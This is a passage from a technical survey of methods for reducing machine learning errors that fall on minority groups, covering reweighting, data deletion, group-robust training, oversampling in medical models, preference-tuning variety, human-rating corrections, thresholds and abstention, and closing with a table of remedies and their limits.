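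In *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Lin, Gupta and Jagadish (2024) balance outcomes within much narrower groups. Their program searches for combinations of traits for which the ratio of positive to negative labels differs sharply from that in similar groups. In one set of American criminal records, defendants aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences had 2.22 reoffenders for every non-reoffender, compared with 0.64 in neighbouring groups. A model trained on these records wrongly predicted reoffending for 96.5% of the non-reoffenders in this group, but for 27.6% of non-reoffenders overall. Correcting such ratios reduced unfairness between subgroups for every type of model tested.

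The correction is questionable in this example, because previous offences are evidence about future ones. If the ratio is accurate, about 69% of the group reoffend, and a model trained on a balanced sample will underestimate their risk. The high false positive rate is largely due to a fault in the decision rule, which turns a 69% chance of reoffending into a prediction that nearly everyone in the group will reoffend.

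A developer can check whether a group's share of the training data matters before paying for more records. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, did this for models that predict diabetes and heart disease years in advance. They varied each group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of people with and without the disease fixed, then simulated adding more records. Better representation of age groups looked likely to narrow the gaps between them, but the gaps by sex and education appeared unrelated to representation. Paying to recruit more people of one sex would therefore probably not have closed the gap between the sexes.

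### Removing records

Deleting training examples can help when some of them make the model less accurate on a minority. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) describes a method from MIT that estimates how each example affects accuracy on the worst-off group, then deletes the most harmful ones. It needs no group labels for the training data. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the method reduced that group's error more than balancing did, while deleting about 42% as many examples.

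Feldman and Zhang's experiments suggested that deleting the most unusual images could remove the only ones that help a model with a rare case. The MIT method carries less of that risk because it removes examples based on their estimated harm, so it should keep unusual images that help. But it can't supply information missing from the data. It also measures accuracy against recorded labels, so if those labels undervalue a group, it might delete the records that contradict the prejudice.

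Language model developers delete text on a far larger scale, usually without checking the effect on minorities. *AboutMe* (2024) examines ten filters for web pages. Some score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia, while others apply rules about length, repetition, symbols and how often common English words appear. An accurate and useful page can fail any of these tests.

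The clearest evidence of harm concerns C4, a large collection of web text whose makers removed pages containing words on a block list. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), this list disproportionately removed African American English. A block list can also discard a whole subject, because a page of advice on sexual health may contain the same words as pornography. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites research which found that a filter trained to prefer text like Wikipedia, books and newswire implies a judgement about whose writing is valuable. According to the survey, whether quality filters help at all is an open question. RefinedWeb's developers used none for their collection and put the computing power into removing duplicates instead.

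Looser filters would make models more familiar with dialects, which should reduce errors caused by misunderstanding. They might not reduce prejudice, because *Data Caricatures* found that open training collections often both underrepresent and misrepresent African American English.

### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of the average loss over everyone, Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 to minimize the highest group average:

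choose the model with the smallest value of max(average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

Group distributionally robust optimization gives every group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each batch of examples, the program measures the loss in every group and multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls the speed of adjustment. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. For example, if two groups start at 50% each with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1, the new weights are about 35% and 65%. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining weight until its loss falls or another group's becomes higher.

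This method can fail when a large neural network memorizes its training data. If the network fits every training record perfectly, the loss is zero in every group, so the method has no basis for giving one group more weight, even if the network gets 3% of new majority cases wrong and 30% of new minority cases. Developers therefore combine the method with strong regularization, such as a heavy penalty on complexity, or stop training early. The network then can't fit every record, so the training losses still show which group it does badly on. This may make the network less accurate for atypical people within each group, since Feldman's theory implies that rare cases need memorization.

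Training to minimize the worst-off group's error can reduce estimator bias that comes from averaging, but not the irreducible error that remains because the recorded features are limited. Suppose one group's error can't fall below 20% with those features, while another's could be 2%. The highest error is 20% whether the second group's is 2% or 19%, so both results meet the objective equally well.

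### Choosing which groups to protect

Someone has to define the groups first. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that using the groups that show a gap, such as women and men, can worsen the results, even though they are the natural choice.

One chest X-ray model did better for one sex than the other. Researchers tried balancing the sexes and altering the parts of the images that differ between women and men, but neither closed the gap, which counts against breast tissue as the explanation for that model. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as shortcuts to a diagnosis, and that the proportion of patients with these objects differed between women and men. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

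Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four data sets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In each, a shortcut matched the correct label in 95% of one group's training examples and 80% of the other's. In the X-rays, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the groups were women and men. In the test data, the shortcut was unrelated to the label. Across 306 models, the researchers compared four remedies with ordinary training, changing only how they divided the examples into groups. The table gives the average results for two of the remedies, worst-off training and resampling, which draws equally from every group. All the accuracy figures compare the original two groups.

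| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between the groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, label and the two groups | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping patients by the attribute that showed a performance gap lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by sex, for example, couldn't help with the pacemaker shortcut, because the shortcut works for 80% of one sex and 95% of the other, and so for between 80% and 95% of any mixture of the two. The model needs training data in which the shortcut works only half the time. Grouping patients by pacemaker and diagnosis achieves this, because the program can then give more weight to sick patients without pacemakers and healthy patients with them.

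Mistakes in the group labels did surprisingly little harm. Even when half of the shortcut-and-label groupings were subject to random error, the worse-off group's accuracy was 74.1%, still higher than with ordinary training. Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference.

The researchers knew which groups to use because they had built the shortcut themselves. A hospital usually doesn't know this, and it may not have recorded who has a pacemaker. The experiments also tested only shortcuts, so they give no reason to avoid grouping by sex when the signs of a disease really differ between women and men.

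### Corrections for small patient groups

Medical data often include few patients from a minority group, and few of those patients have the outcome a model is meant to predict. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) used one data set in which 9.6% of the 14,681 training records came from Black patients and 13.5% of all patients died in hospital. The model may therefore have had only about 190 deaths of Black patients to learn from. It failed to predict 39% of all deaths and 50% of deaths among Black patients.

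As a correction, the researchers copied the records of patients in one group who died. They added up to 19 sets of copies, trained a model at each step, and chose the one that worked best for that group on separate validation data. They then used that model only for that group. In four groups that the original model had served poorly, the share of deaths caught improved by 6% to 38%. Three more complex techniques that create synthetic patients, including the SMOTE method from the heart-disease study, did not substantially reduce the differences by race and age.

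A second data set, on five-year survival after breast cancer, gives better evidence that it matters which group's records are copied. The original model correctly predicted 62% of deaths among Asian patients. Training with extra copies of Asian patients' records raised this to 78%, while using extra copies of Black or Hispanic patients' records lowered it to 55% and 58%, respectively. The hospital data were less consistent. The model built for Black patients gave the best predictions for Asian and Hispanic patients, so some of the benefit may have come from training on more deaths, regardless of group.

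Giving the chosen records more weight worked about as well as copying them, while giving all deaths more weight barely changed the results for Asian patients. Among hospital patients under 30, the correction caught more deaths but flagged so many more survivors that the average of its success rates for deaths and survivors fell. This group already had many false alarms, since only 9% of these patients whom the original model flagged had died.

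Copying a group's data adds no new information about how a disease appears in that group. It only gives the existing data more influence, which offsets the majority's weight in the average. Afrose and colleagues state that the method does not correct underdiagnosis or faulty measurement.

### When equality makes people worse off

Afrose and colleagues measure inequality by dividing the best-served group's result by the worst-served group's, and count a ratio below 1.25 as fair. Suppose a model catches 80% of deaths in one group and 50% in another, a ratio of 1.6. If a new version catches 60% in the first group and still 50% in the second, the ratio falls to 1.2. The new version counts as fair, even though it misses more deaths in the first group and catches no more in the second.

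This objection applies to any remedy that researchers judge only by the gap between groups. In the face recognition experiments, for example, the gap between men and women was smallest in the mix where men's results had clearly worsened. Worst-off training is less vulnerable, because lowering the better-served group's accuracy doesn't improve its objective. However, it will still lower that group's accuracy a lot if doing so raises the other group's even slightly.

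Accepting some loss of accuracy for one group can be reasonable when the groups must share a fixed number of training records or a single threshold. It is much harder to defend when the developer could keep the old model for the first group and use the new one for the second. Comparing each group's error before and after the change shows which case applies.

### Restoring minority answers in language models

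The simplest remedy for a language model that keeps giving the same answer is to ask for several. The paper that measured raters' preference for familiar text also proposed this method, called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists the method among ways to collect more varied answers for preference tuning, so it could help in training models as well as prompting them.

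The method needs no training. It relies on the fact that models can often describe a range of answers that they don't produce when asked for one. It can correct a faulty way of choosing an answer, but not faulty knowledge. If 30% of people hold a view and the model puts it at 5%, the view will appear one time in 20, which is better than never but still too rarely. More variety isn't always an improvement, since random answers would also be varied.

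Developers more often raise the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely at every step. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that such settings often fail to restore meaningful variety because the model's word probabilities are badly calibrated. A higher temperature also makes wrong words more likely where only one word makes sense. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, a tuned model at a temperature of 1.4 began to produce strings of non-words.

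Their own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, is a new objective for preference tuning. β still controls how closely the model stays to the original, but variety has its own setting, α:

average score + α × (variety of the answers) − β × (improbability of the answers under the original model)

Variety here is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. With two answers, A and B, and a share p of raters who prefer A, the best solution is

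tuned odds of A = (original odds of A)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. When α is 1 and the original model was equally likely to give A or the alternative, the tuned model gives A exactly as often as raters prefer it.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on small Mistral models. In one test, the models had up to 128 attempts at each of a set of school mathematics problems. A hard problem resembles a minority case in that the model seldom gives the right answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a model with ordinary tuning and by one with α 10% higher than β.

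| Problems | One attempt, ordinary | One attempt, new objective | 128 attempts, ordinary | 128 attempts, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| Hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

The extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and someone who asks a chatbot once would be better off with ordinary tuning. Raising the ordinary model's temperature slightly, to 1.1, also increased the last figure to 54.1%. When the researchers added a rule that excludes very improbable words, ordinary tuning did better on the hard school problems, while the new objective did better on a more difficult set.

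On multiple-choice questions, the new objective made the models' probabilities more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers. The researchers also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. When α was twice β, the responses took a wider range of positions than the ordinary model's and were more coherent than responses at a high temperature. But nobody compared this range with the views of real people, so the result does not show better representation.

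The settings that performed well also produce answers far from proportional to raters' preferences. All these tests used a β of 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer A and the original model has no preference, ordinary tuning gives A 98% of the time. Making α 10% higher than β leaves this at about 98%, and doubling α reduces it to 88%. Reaching 60% would take an α of 1. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines well before that, perhaps partly because ordinary tuning filters out raters' random errors.

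Further training on real survey answers can bring the variety of a model's answers closer to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on three large opinion surveys and compared how often two answers from the same model matched with how often two people's answers did. Before this training, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Very small training sets could make answers less varied, and the model that began closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

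A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. If 70% of a group answer yes and a model answers yes 30% of the time, the model's answers match each other as often as the group's do. The researchers left out any group with fewer than 60 respondents to a question, so the smallest minorities were not tested. Ziaei's survey training made answers less varied, perhaps partly because its prompts described individuals in detail, whereas Skobelev and colleagues' prompts described only a demographic group.

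### Better measurements and human ratings

Some of the most effective changes don't alter the learning method. When an algorithm predicted patients' number of chronic illnesses instead of their health spending, the Black share of patients selected for extra care nearly doubled. Researchers who use language models to estimate opinion can make a similar change by measuring some of the opinions directly.

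In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) had models rate how polite or offensive short texts were, then used a small number of human ratings to correct the average for each age group. If a model's average is 2.5, and people over 50 rate a sample of the texts 0.6 lower on average than the model does, the corrected average for that group is 1.9. The correction assumes that the sample is random, or that the researchers adjust for how they chose it.

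One trial compared two ways of spending a fixed budget of human ratings. The first was to choose ratings at random. The second was to start at random, find which groups the model judged least accurately, and collect more ratings from those groups. The table shows the average error of GPT-5.2's estimates in percentage points.

| Method | Politeness, aged 50+ | Politeness, all age groups | Offensiveness, aged 50+ | Offensiveness, all age groups |
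|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a few examples, no correction | 16.3 | 7.5 | over 24 | 14.2 |
| Correction, ratings chosen at random | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction, more ratings from badly judged groups | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

For offensiveness, almost all of the improvement came from having any human ratings. Directing those ratings to the over-50s reduced that group's error by a further 0.4 points but raised the average error by about two points. This targeting worked better for politeness, where it reduced the over-50s' error by 2.4 points and raised the average error by 0.7. Telling the model to answer as someone over 50 did not help with offensiveness, where the error was 28.4 points.

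### Thresholds, abstention and human review

Changing the threshold can correct a decision when the scores are informative. The British police test showed that this remedy is powerful but leads to missed matches. Setting a separate threshold for each group is harder when the groups are small. When Afrose and colleagues tried it, results for large groups barely changed and results for small ones got worse, probably because a few hundred validation patients, or fewer, were not enough to choose the best threshold reliably.

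A system can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This helps a minority only if the system has low confidence in the minority cases it gets wrong. Suppose it misjudges 80 of 1,000 majority patients, with low confidence in 60 of those cases, and 20 of 100 minority patients, with low confidence in only five. If doctors correctly settle every case they receive, the error rate falls from 8% to 2% for the majority, but only from 20% to 15% for the minority. Both groups gain, but the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's rises from 2.5 to 7.5.

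Even a simple model can make confident mistakes that abstention won't catch. In the blood-test example with a single cut-off, the model gave the ten overlooked minority patients a 90% chance of being healthy, so a system that abstained when its confidence was below 80% would have passed none of them to a doctor. Abstention also won't catch a prejudiced label that a model has learned to predict with confidence. It works better for facts that appear once or never in the training data, if developers stop rewarding guesses.

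Human review has a similar limitation when people check only the cases a system flags. In the rare-disease screening example, doctors could clear the 618 patients flagged by mistake, but they would never see the 111 whose disease the model missed. Checking a random sample of the patients the model didn't flag would at least help estimate how many such cases there were, and would provide some of the outcomes that selective labels leave out.

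Reviewers need time, relevant information and a reason to disagree with the system. Some British police investigators acted on face matches without enough other checks, while physicians using RareLens did better than physicians alone. Reviewers can also have the same fault as the model. Native Japanese speakers rated the friendliness of learners' emails more harshly than the models did, so asking them to check the scores would probably have increased the penalty.

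### Matching remedies to errors

| Source of error | Remedy that reduced it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records of a group whose signs differ | More records from that group | Gains shrink as its share approaches half |
| Wrong base rate | Adjusting the outputs to the new rate | The disease must look the same in both places |
| A shortcut that fails for some people | Worst-off training or resampling, grouped by shortcut and label | Somebody must identify the shortcut |
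| Misleading training examples | Deleting those that most harm the worst-off group | Relies on accurate labels |
| Very few recorded deaths in a small patient group | Copying those records or giving them more weight | Adds no information and can increase false alarms |
| Past inequality in the recorded outcomes | Adding favourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group | Gives the model a false base rate |
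| A poor proxy label | Predicting something closer to what matters | The new label may be a proxy too |
| Missing information about a case | Further measurements, such as laboratory tests | Cost, and the need to suspect a problem first |
| A threshold that causes many false matches | A higher threshold | Misses more true matches |
| Preference tuning that exaggerates a majority | A separate setting for variety | Remains far from proportional at settings that work well |
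| Too little learned from real answers | About 3,000 survey answers | Matches the amount of variety, not necessarily the opinions |
| A model's wrong estimate of a group's ratings | A small sample of that group's own ratings | Very small samples leave large errors |
| Learned prejudice against a dialect | None of these remedies | More text of the same kind may strengthen it |
| Outcomes known only for people already selected | None of these remedies | Requires outcomes for people whom the earlier decision excluded |
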